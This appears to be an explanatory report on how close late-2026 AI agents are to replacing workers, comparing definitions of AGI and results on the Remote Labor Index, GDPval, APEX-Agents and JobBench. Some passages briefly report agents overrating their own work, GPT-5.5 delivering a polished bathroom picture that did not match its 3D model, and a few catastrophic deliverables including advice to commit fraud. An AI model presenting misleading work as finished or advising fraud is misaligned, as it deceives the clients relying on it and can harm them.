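# How far current large language models are from replacing human workers, and which system forecasters should forecast

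## What it would mean for an AI system to replace a worker

A large language model is a computer program that developers train on very large amounts of text, and then on feedback and practice problems, until it can respond to a request with useful writing or code. The leading models in December 2026 are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. Companies use such models for software, reports, research and correspondence, which people are otherwise paid to produce. People who forecast employment, wages or growth therefore have to consider how far the models can replace those workers.

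What it would mean for an AI system to replace a worker depends on which system the forecaster has in mind. The systems on sale now do some skilled work alone and help with much more. A general human substitute would be an AI system that an employer could use in place of a person across a wide range of jobs, without redesigning the work around it. Nobody sells one yet, though several companies are trying to build something close to it. A prediction about "AI and jobs" may be right about one kind of system and badly wrong about the other.

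### Models, agents and scaffolds

On its own, a language model takes in text or images and produces an output. It cannot open a spreadsheet or send an email. An agent is a language model that takes actions on a computer over many steps, such as editing files or using programs, to finish a task. The scaffold is the software around the model that turns it into an agent by giving it tools, memory, instructions and repeated attempts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "scaffolding" in much the same sense, for the tools and the code that connects them to the model.

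*Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems for office and professional work, calls the same layer a harness. The harness gathers the instructions, files and record of earlier steps that the model needs at that moment. The model proposes an action, and the harness carries it out in the workspace (the files, applications and records where the work takes place). The harness then returns the result to the model, which proposes the next action. The loop continues until the work meets the conditions for completion or somebody stops it.

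A scaffold can change results a great deal while the model stays the same. *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024), a long essay by a former OpenAI employee, gives an early example from SWE-bench, a test made of real software problems. GPT-4 solved about 2% of the problems alone and between 14% and 23% with the scaffold of a product called Devin. The essay also cites METR, an organisation that evaluates models, which found that performance on its own agent tasks rose from 5% to nearly 40% with the same underlying model, through further training, tools and better scaffolding. Current agents score far higher, but forecasters still cannot say definitely what a model can do until someone specifies the scaffold. Today's systems can also improve in a year when nobody trains a new model.

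### Four different claims

A task is a piece of work with its own result, such as a corrected program or a completed tax return. A job is a changing set of tasks that one person is responsible for. Automation means that a system does a task without the worker, while augmentation means that it helps the worker do the task faster or better. People who say that AI "can replace" a worker often confuse tasks with jobs, and what a system can do with what employers do with it, so the phrase can mean at least four different things.

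The most modest meaning of "replace a worker" is that a system can do some task the worker does. Even this requires a standard for when the task is complete. Xu and colleagues point to AndroidWorld, a test of agents that operate phones. It counts a messaging task as complete only when the intended message appears in the phone's message database, regardless of whether the agent says it sent the message.

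A system that can do a task may still not do it at an acceptable cost. The cost includes computing, failed attempts and the time a person spends checking the work. Suppose an agent prepares a tax return for five dollars of computing, and an accountant then needs two hours to review it. If the accountant could have prepared the return in two and a half hours, the firm gains very little, even though the agent can do the task.

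Doing a whole job is harder still, because the system must handle every task in it, including those nobody wrote down, and keep track of how the tasks affect one another.

The final claim is that employers actually use AI where they would otherwise pay a person. Such use can lag far behind what AI can do. The founder of Town, a company that makes AI assistants, told Platformer that AI touches perhaps 10 or 20 percent of a knowledge worker's work. That is a guess by someone with a product to sell, so the exact figure deserves little weight, but he could hold that view and still think the models capable of much more. Firms can also give AI a role before it can do the whole job. PYMNTS's *The AI Hire Doesn't Answer to Anyone* (2026) reported on a study that found AI agents on company organisation charts, and raised the question of who is responsible for the work when the agents fail. An agent's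 place on the chart is evidence that the firm uses it, but not that it does everything a person in that position would do.

### Three definitions of the substitute

OpenAI's charter contains the best-known description of a human substitute. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The wording dates from 2018, when The Next Web reported on the new charter in *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018).

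OpenAI's definition requires a system to outperform people at "most" economically valuable work. That work includes physical work and work with other people, such as plumbing and nursing. But a system can meet the definition while failing at a large minority of the work, and physical work might well make up that minority. OpenAI does not specify whether to count tasks, hours or wages, and the choice could easily decide whether a given system qualifies. The definition also does not mention cost. Read literally, it includes a system that outperforms people at ten times their wage, which no employer would want. It does not mention learning on the job either, so it requires such learning only to the extent that a system needs it to outperform people who do learn.

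OpenAI has not tightened the wording since. In *Our principles*, Sam Altman (2026) keeps AGI at the centre of the company's mission but does not define it. In *Built for broad benefit*, OpenAI expects people to keep setting direction, making tradeoffs and taking responsibility as AI becomes more capable. That is consistent with the charter only because its definition covers "most" work rather than all of it, so a system could meet the definition while nearly every firm still needs people.

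Aschenbrenner's "drop-in remote worker" is more demanding in this respect because he starts from the job. He imagines an agent that joins a company, is onboarded like a new employee, messages colleagues, uses the company's software, and works independently for weeks to complete a large project. In 2024, he thought three improvements to chatbots would produce such an agent: they would have to absorb a company's documents and past conversations, work on one problem for weeks instead of minutes, and operate a computer as a person does. The result would automate "all the jobs that could be done remotely", and he considered it plausible by 2027.

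Aschenbrenner's description covers work with other people, at least where a call or message will do, but not physical work, and he allows that robotics might take longer. It also includes a form of learning on the job. He observes that a new hire is of little use five minutes after arriving and quite useful a month later, and suggests closing that gap for a model by giving it a very large amount of company material to read while it works. Elsewhere in the essay, he concedes that people turn what they have read into lasting skill through practice, and that models then had no equivalent way to store what they had picked up. His definition doesn't include cost, although his other assumptions imply a low one. He supposes that a person thinks at about 100 tokens (words or fragments of words) a minute, and quotes a price of three cents per thousand tokens for a 2024 model. An hour of model thinking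 at that rate would cost about 18 cents, excluding the cost of checking the result.

The term "drop-in" also implies a prediction about adoption. Aschenbrenner argues that firms must change their procedures and build new infrastructure before they benefit much from weaker models, whereas a drop-in worker fits into existing procedures. Firms might therefore still be adapting to the weaker models when the drop-in worker arrives, and the economic value of AI could then jump instead of rising smoothly. This argument depends on the premise that the agent needs no special arrangements.

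Some of what Aschenbrenner described is already on sale. According to Xu and colleagues, agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code can, with a suitable setup, support work that lasts several days. The Star's *Meet the new AI coworker who won’t stop snitching to your boss* (2026) describes Junior, which the startup Kuse AI sells as an AI employee. Junior can draw on company data, and before six one Monday morning it messaged a sales team about three proposals that nobody had followed up. This fits part of Aschenbrenner's description, but reminding a sales team about proposals is still far from doing the selling.

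Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, sets a narrower standard in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026). The AI must equal the majority of human experts at "most intellectual tasks you can do with a computer". He explicitly excludes the physical world, dealings with other people, and most actual jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many. He does not mention cost or learning. After trying Claude Fable 5.2 on a range of projects, he judged it "almost" AGI by this standard. He uses the term "jagged AGI", after jagged capability, which means having abilities far above human level on some tasks and below it on others that people find similar.

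| | OpenAI's charter | Aschenbrenner | Mollick |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it counts | Economically valuable work | Whole jobs | Intellectual tasks |
| How much of it | Most | All that people could do remotely | Most that people can do with a computer |
| Physical work | Part of the total, but a system may fail at it | Outside | Outside |
| Work with other people | Part of the total, but a system may fail at it | Inside, by message and call | Outside |
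| Cost | No condition | No condition, though his figures imply a low cost | No condition |
| Learning on the job | No condition | Inside, as onboarding | No condition |

The three definitions cannot be ranked on a single scale. A system could meet Mollick's definition and replace hardly anyone, because he excludes the parts of a job that do not happen on a screen. A perfect drop-in remote worker might still not meet OpenAI's definition, if more than half of the work that definition covers needs hands or physical presence. Aschenbrenner's definition is closest to the general human substitute, and the two coincide for work that people can do through a computer. But the general human substitute also has a condition on cost, because an employer could not replace a person with a system that cost much more.

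### One job in eight tasks

An accountant's job shows how the claims about tasks and jobs differ. O*NET OnLine's *How do they match*, part of the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations, lists tasks such as preparing tax returns, budgets, financial statements and audit reports. A careers profile, *Accountants and Auditors*, adds processing invoices, directing staff who keep financial records, and representing clients before tax authorities. The table groups these duties into eight tasks for one imaginary accountant, with invented hours to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

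| Task | Hours a week | What the work has to achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Process invoices | 6 | The right supplier receives the right sum |
| Prepare tax returns | 8 | The client files a correct return |
| Maintain budgets | 5 | Managers can compare planned and actual costs |
| Prepare financial statements | 6 | The statements match the records |
| Write up audit findings | 3 | Readers learn what the audit found |
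| Advise clients | 5 | The client understands a plan and acts on it |
| Direct record-keeping staff | 4 | Other people do their work properly |
| Represent clients and answer for the figures | 3 | An authority, a court or a lender accepts the account |

Suppose an agent does the first five of the accountant's eight tasks to a professional standard. Those tasks take 28 of the accountant's 40 hours a week, so the agent has taken over most of the job, whether measured by tasks or hours. If checking the agent's work takes four hours, the accountant has 16 hours of work left each week. An accountant in practice alone would probably take on more clients and see the change as augmentation. A firm with ten such accountants and a fixed amount of business would need 160 hours of human work a week instead of 400, which four people could do. Six accountants could lose their jobs even though the agent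 cannot do the whole job of any one of them, but the firm would still need the other four.

More intelligence alone would not necessarily enable an AI system to do the three remaining tasks. O*NET OnLine lists advising clients on estates and other long-range plans as part of an accountant's work, which involves getting clients to disclose what matters and to trust the answer. Even people who build AI systems vary in their willingness to deal with one. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote in a post reproduced by Willison (2026) that staff there dislike being contacted for help by a colleague's ChatGPT, even when they would gladly have done the same work for the colleague. Other duties depend on the accountant's standing. Accountants certify financial statements and testify in legal matters, as the careers publisher Vault notes. A lender relies on a certificate partly because an identifiable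 person can get into trouble over it. Improving the model would not give it that standing, though a legislature or a profession could change the rules for AI systems.

Dividing the job into tasks also makes the first five look more self-contained than they are. Xu and colleagues distinguish work in which responsibility ends at delivery from work in which it continues, because other people must still approve the result or later events require someone to revisit it. Responsibility for a tax return can continue after filing, since the tax authority may ask about a deduction fourteen months later, and someone has to know why the client claimed it. The accountant who handled the invoices may remember that the supplier changed its bank details twice that spring, which wasn't part of any listed task at the time.

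The list of tasks will also change. The duties in the government catalogue include checking, before a new system goes into use, whether it will work as planned. An accounting firm that brings in agents for the first five tasks gives its accountants more of this checking to do.

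## Complete freelance projects: the Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index is a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can complete 240 self-contained freelance projects, such as making a product video. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, released it in October 2025. An agent receives the materials that a freelancer worked from, and human judges decide whether a client would accept the agent's work in place of the freelancer's.

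Each project is a task rather than a whole job, so a score on the index is only indirect evidence about jobs. But the tasks are large, and whether a paying client would accept the work is much closer to what an employer cares about than whether a model can answer exam questions.

### From the brief to the automation rate

To build the *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) started from the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers, and removed those they could not test in a standard way. They then recruited 358 freelancers, who had worked an average of 2,341 hours on the site, and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. After several rounds of review, they had 240 projects in 23 categories, including video, 3D modelling, architecture, graphic design, audio production, game development and data analysis.

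Every project has a written brief that describes the work and a folder of input files, such as photographs, measurements or a voice recording. It also includes the deliverable that the professional produced, usually for a paying client. The agent receives the brief and the input files but not the deliverable. The developers have published ten projects and keep the other 230 private so that future models cannot train on them.

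When the agent finishes, a judge reads the brief, looks through the professional's deliverable and compares the agent's files with it. The judge then chooses one of three ratings:

1. The agent's work is worse than the professional's, and a reasonable client would not accept it.
2. The agent's work meets the brief as well as the professional's does, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. A reasonable client would accept the agent's work, and its overall quality is higher than the professional's.

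Three people judge each project independently, and the majority decides. The automation rate is the percentage of projects that receive a 2 or a 3.

Judges assessed each project as a whole, from the client's point of view. The researchers had first considered detailed checklists for each project, but a design could satisfy the items on a checklist and still fall short of professional standards. If the professional's version had small flaws that the client had evidently tolerated, judges were to tolerate similar flaws in the agent's version. Judges had up to 20 minutes for each project, took 11.4 minutes on average, and agreed with one another 94.4% of the time. The researchers rechecked every success, and two of them also re-examined 50 random projects and found no good work that the judges had wrongly rejected. Overly harsh judging is therefore unlikely to explain the low scores of 2025.

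### Prices, hours and failures

The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. The averages are much higher, at 28.9 hours and $632.60, because the set includes a few very large projects, up to 450 hours and $22,500. Dividing the average price by the average time gives about $22 an hour. The freelancers reported the times and prices themselves, and some of the prices are estimates of what it would cost to redo the work. The projects total more than 6,000 hours of work worth $143,991.

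Manus, a commercial product, was the best agent in the first round, with an automation rate of 2.5%. Professionals had charged $1,720 for the projects that Manus completed, or 1.2% of the value of the whole set, so these projects were cheaper on average than the rest.

Mazeika and colleagues also calculate "autoflation", the percentage by which the total cost of the projects would fall if every client used the cheapest method that worked. If an agent can do a $200 project for $5, its cost falls to $5. If the agent fails, the cost stays at $200, which excludes what the client spent on the failed attempt and on discovering that it had failed. Excluding the computing costs hardly mattered in 2025, when an attempt cost $2.34 on average, but it matters more now that agents have much larger budgets.

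To find out why the agents failed, the researchers grouped the reasons judges wrote in roughly 400 evaluations. A deliverable could have several faults, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Fault | Share of AI deliverables | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% | Childlike drawings made of simple shapes |
| Incomplete work | 35.7% | A video of 8 seconds where the client wanted 8 minutes |
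| Corrupted or unusable files | 17.6% | An empty file |
| Inconsistencies | 14.8% | A house that changes appearance from one view to the next |

A person would notice many of these faults on opening the file. The researchers attribute many of the failures to agents being unable to check and correct their own work, especially in architecture and game development, where checking requires looking at the result or trying it out. The agents did better when the work was mostly text, code, sound or a single image. Their successes included sound effects for a retro video game, a pair of Halloween advertisements for Facebook, and interactive charts.

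### Scores from October 2025 to November 2026

By February 2026, the top score had risen only to 4.17%, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 working in a product called Claude Cowork. In July, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported scores for three newer models. The highest was 15.8%, for Claude Fable 5.

Some reports from July, including Clark's AI research newsletter *Import AI 464* (2026), give Fable 5 a score of 16.1%. According to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), US export controls had interrupted the test after 218 of the 240 projects. A score of 16.1% on 218 projects corresponds to 35 successes, which would be 14.6% of all 240 if Fable 5 had failed the remaining 22. The later score of 15.8% corresponds to 38 successes out of 240, which would mean that Fable 5 succeeded on three of those 22.

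The next jump was much larger. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9, scored 41.3%, according to *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026), an analyst's essay that takes the figure from Anthropic's published comparisons. The essay gives about 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The July version of the official leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, ends with Fable 5, so the November scores in the table below come from the essay. The last column converts each percentage into a number of projects.

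| Date | Model or agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 15 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 20 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

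The four-project rise from Manus to Opus 4.6 could easily be luck, and Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra are only one project apart. Scale Labs gives no confidence intervals for the automation rate. If the 240 projects were a random sample of similar work, the margin of error on 41.3% would be about six points either way, so chance could not explain the difference between Fable 5 and Fable 5.2. Manus produced most of its deliverables in June 2025, four months before its score came out, so the improvement from 2.5% to 41.3% took about 17 months rather than the 13 counted from publication.

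### How much of the rise came from the scaffold

The developers improved the scaffold between the first tests and those of July 2026, so differences in scores can reflect the scaffold as well as the models. In 2025, sessions in the computer-use scaffold ended after an hour by default. In July 2026, each agent had up to 24 hours on a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional applications, and a graphics processor when the work needed one. It could operate the applications by taking a screenshot, clicking or typing, and taking another screenshot. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5.

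The developers also added a second agent as a critic. The Center for AI Safety had found that agents overrated their own work and rarely examined it closely. The critic opens the finished files, takes screenshots and compares the work with the brief, as a demanding client would. It sends its objections to the first agent, which revises the work, and the cycle repeats until the critic approves the work or the budget runs out. The developers found that this loop improved results, but they did not publish scores with and without it.

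A critic of this kind should help most with faults that were common in 2025, such as empty files and videos that stop after a few seconds. It may help less with poor quality, the most common fault, because an agent told that its drawing looks childish may still be unable to produce a better one.

Some evidence suggests that a better scaffold was not enough for the earlier models. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) suspected that the first tests had understated what the models could do, partly because of the one-hour limit and the lack of suitable software. The developers told the reviewers that they had since installed more software and extended the time limit considerably. With those improvements, Claude Opus 4.5 still completed only nine projects. Computer use did not help every model either. In the original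 tests, GPT-5 completed four projects by typing commands and two by operating a screen, although a difference of two projects is weak evidence.

The July scores allow a rough estimate of how much the scaffold contributed. The number of successful projects rose by 32, from 6 for Manus to 38 for Fable 5. Opus 4.8 had the same kind of scaffold as Fable 5, including the critic, and completed 20. Fable 5's lead of 18 projects over Opus 4.8 therefore came from the better model or its larger budget. The other 14 came from some mixture of scaffold and model. If the scaffold were responsible for all 14, it would explain 44% of the rise, but then Opus 4.8 would be no better at this work than the agents of 2025, which is hard to believe.

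This estimate assumes that the scaffold adds about the same number of successes to any model. It might well add more to a strong model, which can act on criticism that a weak one cannot use. In that case, the old scaffold would have reduced Fable 5's successful projects by much more than 14. Settling this would require running an older model in the new scaffold and Fable 5 in the old one, and the July results include neither test.

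Fable 5's larger budget probably mattered less than it seems. The developers tripled it because Fable 5 costs more per token, and they set the limits so that few projects would reach them. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, lists Fable 5.2 at twice the price of Opus 5.5. If the ratio was similar in July, tripling the budget bought only 1.5 times as many tokens. More spending also does not always improve results. Franzen reports that on a coding test, Fable 5.2 scored lower at its highest setting, which cost an average of $44.70 a task, than at a cheaper one.

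Lower token prices are far from enough to explain the rise from 38 projects to 99. Anthropic cut the price of output tokens from $50 per million for Fable 5.1 to $40 for Fable 5.2, and the price of input tokens in the same proportion, so a fixed budget buys 25% more tokens. Other changes to the scaffold might have contributed. But Opus 5.5 completed only 51 projects, so if Anthropic's comparison used similar scaffolds for both models, most of Fable 5.2's lead over Opus 5.5 must come from the model itself.

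Employers can use both the model and the scaffold, so it does not matter to them which one an improvement comes from. It matters more to forecasters, because some scaffold improvements can happen only once. Developers who have already raised the time limit from one hour to 24, and set budgets that agents rarely exhaust, will gain little by raising either further.

The larger budgets also make failure more expensive. A limit of $150 is three quarters of the median freelancer's price. If Fable 5 had spent the full $150 on all 240 projects, it would have spent $36,000, or about $947 for each of its 38 successes, which is more than the average freelancer charged. The actual cost was lower because most projects did not reach the limit. At Fable 5.2's success rate, the same spending would come to about $364 per success. Neither figure includes the time needed to check which projects succeeded.

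### The ring and the apartment

The Center for AI Safety published some of the July deliverables alongside the professionals' work. One client had an engagement ring with an emerald-cut stone (a rectangle with trimmed corners) and wanted the same ring with a marquise-cut stone (a long oval with pointed ends). The agent received a reference photograph and a table of specifications. It had to deliver a 3D model of the new ring and photorealistic pictures of it in rose gold and yellow gold.

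Fable 5's ring was much better than those of earlier models. On closer examination, though, the evaluators found that the prongs, the small metal claws that hold the stone, were crudely rounded, and they considered the design unprofessional. A jeweller would probably have had to redesign the prongs to make the ring, although a client who looked only at the pictures might have been satisfied.

The second client wanted a new bathroom and new furniture layouts for an apartment. According to Brand and Burnham, the professional reported spending 22 hours on the project. The agent had a scanned floor plan from the land registry, photographs of the bathroom and some additional measurements. The brief, which Mazeika and colleagues reproduce, called for three bathroom designs with at least three pictures of each, six furniture layouts, a clean tracing of the floor plan, and separate plans for lighting,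 electrical equipment, floor finishes and the installation of the toilet. The registry's plan was metric, but the client wanted the furniture layouts in feet and inches. All these documents had to describe the same rooms, so an error in tracing one wall could spoil most of the other documents.

GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of the bathroom, but the picture did not match the 3D model delivered with it, which had malformed shapes and no surface textures. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 produced more accurate floor plans and more detailed 3D models, and Fable 5's were the best of the three. Even so, the Center for AI Safety concluded that a client would not accept Fable 5's work on the apartment, the ring, or an animated advertisement for a tree-care company as finished.

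These examples, which come from projects that Fable 5 failed, show how the failures have changed. In 2025 the agents often delivered files that were empty or obviously incomplete. By July 2026, a judge sometimes had to open the 3D model and inspect it to discover that the work was no good. The examples don't show what Fable 5's 38 successes looked like.

### Why an AI judge overstated the newer models

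Human judges are slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried to replace them with an AI agent. It opened both deliverables in real applications, inspected them, and decided whether a client would accept the work being tested. The researchers calibrated this automated judge on four earlier models and agents, adjusting a single threshold until it accepted about the same share of their work as human judges had, which was 3.3% overall. They then used it, without further adjustment, on two models it had not assessed before.

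| Model | Human judges | Automated judge | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 2.9 times |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 2.3 times |

The automated judge accepted GPT-5.5's deliverables on 43 projects, while people accepted them on 15. At least 28 of the judge's acceptances were therefore wrong by the human standard. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would mean identical rankings). It could therefore be useful for telling which of two models is better, but not for measuring how much work a model could do.

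The researchers think the automated judge made mistakes because judging a project takes many of the same skills as doing it. The judge has to open the files in the right application, use it competently and notice what a client would notice. Agents are still weak at this. For example, the judge had to open GPT-5.5's 3D model of the bathroom and examine its geometry to discover that the picture did not match it. An automated judge that cannot reliably use the software will miss the problem. The calibration probably made matters worse, because a threshold strict enough to reject the crude failures of older models may be too lenient for work that looks good but has hidden faults.

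The scaffold's critic is also an AI agent, so it presumably has similar blind spots. GPT-5.5 delivered its misleading picture even though the July scaffold included a critic.

Polished failures could become a problem for human judges too. In the original tests, judges had at most 20 minutes for each project, which was enough when most faults were obvious. Mazeika and colleagues expected judges to need more time, and to agree less often, as the agents' work improved. The researchers could recheck every success in 2025 because there were so few. Rechecking 99 successes for a single model is much more work, and if they do less of it, the automation rate could become somewhat too high.

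### Work that the index leaves out

The projects are more fully specified than ordinary commissions. The freelancer who had done the work supplied the brief and input files, already knowing what the finished product contained. The developers asked for anything missing and kept only projects that an agent could complete without further information. In the original tests, they instructed agents, "Do not ask any questions." In ordinary freelance work, the client for the apartment might look at three bathroom designs and realise that she wanted a bath instead of a shower. The freelancer would then have to find out what she wanted and how much of the old design she would keep.

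The index does not measure how well agents handle such changes, so it could miss a strength as well as a weakness. An agent may misunderstand what the client dislikes, but it can also produce ten revised versions overnight.

The developers also excluded work that depends on other people, including project management, customer service, coaching, tutoring and anything that inherently requires a team. Brand and Burnham add that none of the projects requires knowledge of a company's policies, processes or strategy. This is fairly realistic for freelance work, where the client's brief usually explains what matters, but it is quite unlike the work of most employees.

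Responsibility for a project ends when the judges decide. The developers excluded work whose value only becomes clear later, such as improving a website's position in search results, and work on a client's live systems, where a mistake could do damage. The brief for the apartment project requires the contractor to verify all dimensions on site. The contractor was therefore expected to catch any wrong measurements before building, and the index leaves out the cost of the time this takes.

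These omissions make the index easier than ordinary work, but other selection choices make it harder for AI. The developers excluded content writing because models could already do many of those projects, so including them would have provided little information. They also needed results that judges could view on a web page, which favoured video, design and 3D modelling, where the agents of 2025 were especially weak. The score of 41.3% is therefore not an estimate of the share of remote work that AI can do, which could be higher or lower. It is even less an estimate of the share of jobs that will disappear, as Hinchcliffe also points out.

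Researchers disagree about what a very high score would mean. Mazeika and colleagues accept that a system could score 100% and still be worse than people at the work the index excludes, but they argue that a system able to automate all current remote work, without having been tailored to it, would probably have general skills much like a person's and could therefore learn new jobs as they appeared. A calculator, by contrast, could not learn the jobs that human calculators moved into after it replaced them. Brand and Burnham expect that high scores on this and similar benchmarks would change how professionals work, and that they would spend more of their time planning, delegating and checking. Their expectation fits the index better, because every project in it begins after someone has decided what to commission and ends before anyone has to use the result. The argument about general skills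 depends on a system automating all remote work, whereas the developers selected these 240 projects partly because one person could finish them without talking to anybody.

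## Office and professional tasks graded against human experts

Models do much better on shorter office tasks than on complete freelance projects. Claude Opus 5.5 completed about 21% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* reports that the same model scored 73.5% on APEX-Agents, a test of banking, consulting and legal tasks that take an expert about two hours. Some of the gap arises because some work is harder for models, and the rest comes from how researchers choose the tasks and decide what counts as good work.

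### GDPval and the win-or-tie rate

GDPval is OpenAI's test of office work from 44 occupations. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment maker prepares a price quotation for a potential client. In another, a supervisor at a private investigation firm combines two field reports into one report on an insurance claim.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) chose its occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, it took the occupations with the largest total wages, provided at least 60% of the work was digital. People in these occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. OpenAI has published 220 of them, and its main scores come from those. The median published task takes an expert five hours.

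Each task consists of a request, usually some reference files, and the deliverable that the expert produced. A second professional from the same occupation reads the request and files and ranks the unlabelled human and model deliverables, which takes more than an hour on average. The win-or-tie rate is the percentage of comparisons in which the grader judges the model's work to be as good as the expert's or better. A model exactly as good as the experts would score a little over 50%, because ties count in its favour.

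The graders could sometimes guess which work came from a model. OpenAI's models used many em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

Two GDPval graders agreed 71% of the time, compared with 94.4% on the Remote Labor Index. The difference is probably due more to the work than to the graders, because most AI deliverables on the index in 2025 were obviously bad, whereas GDPval's graders often had to choose between two competent documents. When OpenAI had other experts review deliverables with which GPT-5 had lost, they preferred GPT-5's version in about 23% of their ratings. Such disagreement pulls scores towards 50%. If graders chose the wrong deliverable one time in five, a model whose work was always worse would still win 20% of its comparisons.

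In the first results, from October 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 led with a win-or-tie rate of 47.6%. It did especially well on appearance, such as document formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. Brand and Burnham note that little is known about whether the graders judged as a paying customer would or went by superficial features. Opus 4.1's lead makes this a reasonable worry, since most employers would rather have correct figures than attractive slides.

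By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had the top rate at 74%, winning 60% of its comparisons and tying 14%. A model equal to the experts would have scored 57% with that many ties, so GPT-5.2 Pro was clearly ahead of them on these tasks.

Results for newer models are harder to compare with people's work. The tables on OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra include no GDPval score. Artificial Analysis (2026) runs newer models on the GDPval tasks, but its AI judge compares the models with one another, not with the experts, so the results cannot be converted into win-or-tie rates. In those runs, GPT-6 Astra needed about 24 steps per task, compared with 60 for Claude Fable 5.1. Models have improved so much on similar tests that the 74% win-or-tie rate probably underestimates the best current ones.

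Newer models also have a small advantage that the experts lacked. More than half of the GDPval tasks involve web research, and Brand and Burnham found that about 5% are written as if it were still an earlier date. One task asks for a forward-looking analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, and a model tested today can look up what happened.

### Cluttered folders: APEX-Agents and JobBench

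GDPval supplies only the files that a task needs, while APEX-Agents also includes irrelevant ones. Mercor, a hiring platform that recruits experts for AI work, built the 480 APEX-Agents tasks with investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers. In one task, the agent must decide whether the data exposed in a breach counts as personal data under European law. The agent's folder contains information about the breach and articles on the law, along with files about an unrelated client and privacy laws from outside Europe. About 90% of the tasks call for a written answer, which an AI judge checks against a list of facts.

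The first results were poor. Urwin (2026), in *Your Job Is Still Safe From AI Agents*, reported that Gemini 3 Flash came first with about 25% and GPT-5.2 was the only other model above 20%. Claude Opus 4.6 soon reached 30%. By late September 2026, Mercor listed Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 75.5%, Opus 5.5 at 73.5% and Fable 5.1 at 68.6%, with margins of error of about five points. Mercor had moved to version 1.1 of the test by then, so changes to the tasks may account for some of the rise, though only a drastic change would account for most of it.

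Mercor also has an accounting test, in which agents work across accounting software, spreadsheets and PDFs. Opus 5.5 leads that one with 61.8%.

*JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) makes the reference files harder to use. It draws on a survey in which more than 1,500 workers rated which of their duties they would like to hand over to AI. It has 130 tasks across 35 occupations, with source files that may contradict one another. Half of the tasks form an easier set. The paper compares a task for reporters from GDPval with one of its own. In the GDPval task, the agent receives a packet of sources and must produce one edited article. In the JobBench task, it must compare several years of water-quality data with government guidance, check where pollution exceeded the limits, identify the communities at high risk, and then assemble the story.

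JobBench's grading is also strict. Li and colleagues arranged each task's criteria in chains that follow an expert's reasoning, and an agent gets credit for a chain only if it meets every criterion in it. An agent with a 90% chance of meeting each criterion, independently of the others, would complete a chain of five only 59% of the time.

Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest on the harder tasks, at 45.9%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 42.7%. These scores are the average share of available credit earned, not the share of tasks finished. Opus 4.7 did best in the arts (64.2%) and worst in management (38.8%). The scaffold also affected scores, with GPT-5.4 getting 38.9% in OpenAI's Codex and 33.1% in OpenClaw. Agents had an hour per task. The results are from May 2026 and don't include any of the models that now lead the other tests.

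OpenAI reports scores for newer models on Agents' Last Exam, another broad test of professional workflows. GPT-6 Astra scored 59.3%, Claude Opus 5 55.5% and Claude Fable 5 48.7%. GPT-6 Astra completed about a fifth of the projects on the Remote Labor Index, so its gap is similar to that of Opus 5.5.

### Usable work and excellent work

The standard for success can change a score more than a new model does. Researchers at MIT tested 41 models on more than 11,000 job tasks listed by the US Department of Labor, most of them involving text. People with experience of those jobs scored the models' work from 1 to 9, where 7 meant "minimally sufficient", or usable without edits, and 9 meant "superior". In late 2025, models reached a 7 on about 65% of tasks, but their chance of a 9 never exceeded 50%, according to Bove (2026), in *MIT created duplicate AI workers to tackle thousands of different tasks*.

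The researchers estimated that success rates were rising by up to 11 percentage points a year, so both figures are probably higher now. Success rates were lower for legal and IT jobs than for construction and maintenance, but the construction tasks covered only the text-based part of the job and did not test the ability to build.

On GDPval, GPT-5 won 39% of its comparisons with experts. Other experts rated a sample of the deliverables that lost. They judged the work bad or catastrophic in about 29% of their ratings, and their most common verdict was that it was acceptable but not as good as the expert's. Even if every comparison GPT-5 did not win were counted as a loss, only about 18% of its work would have been unfit for use. The same deliverables could therefore be described as 39% or 82% successful, depending on whether the work had to beat an expert's or only be usable. About 3% of the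 losing deliverables were catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud, and an employer might care more about those than about the rest of the results.

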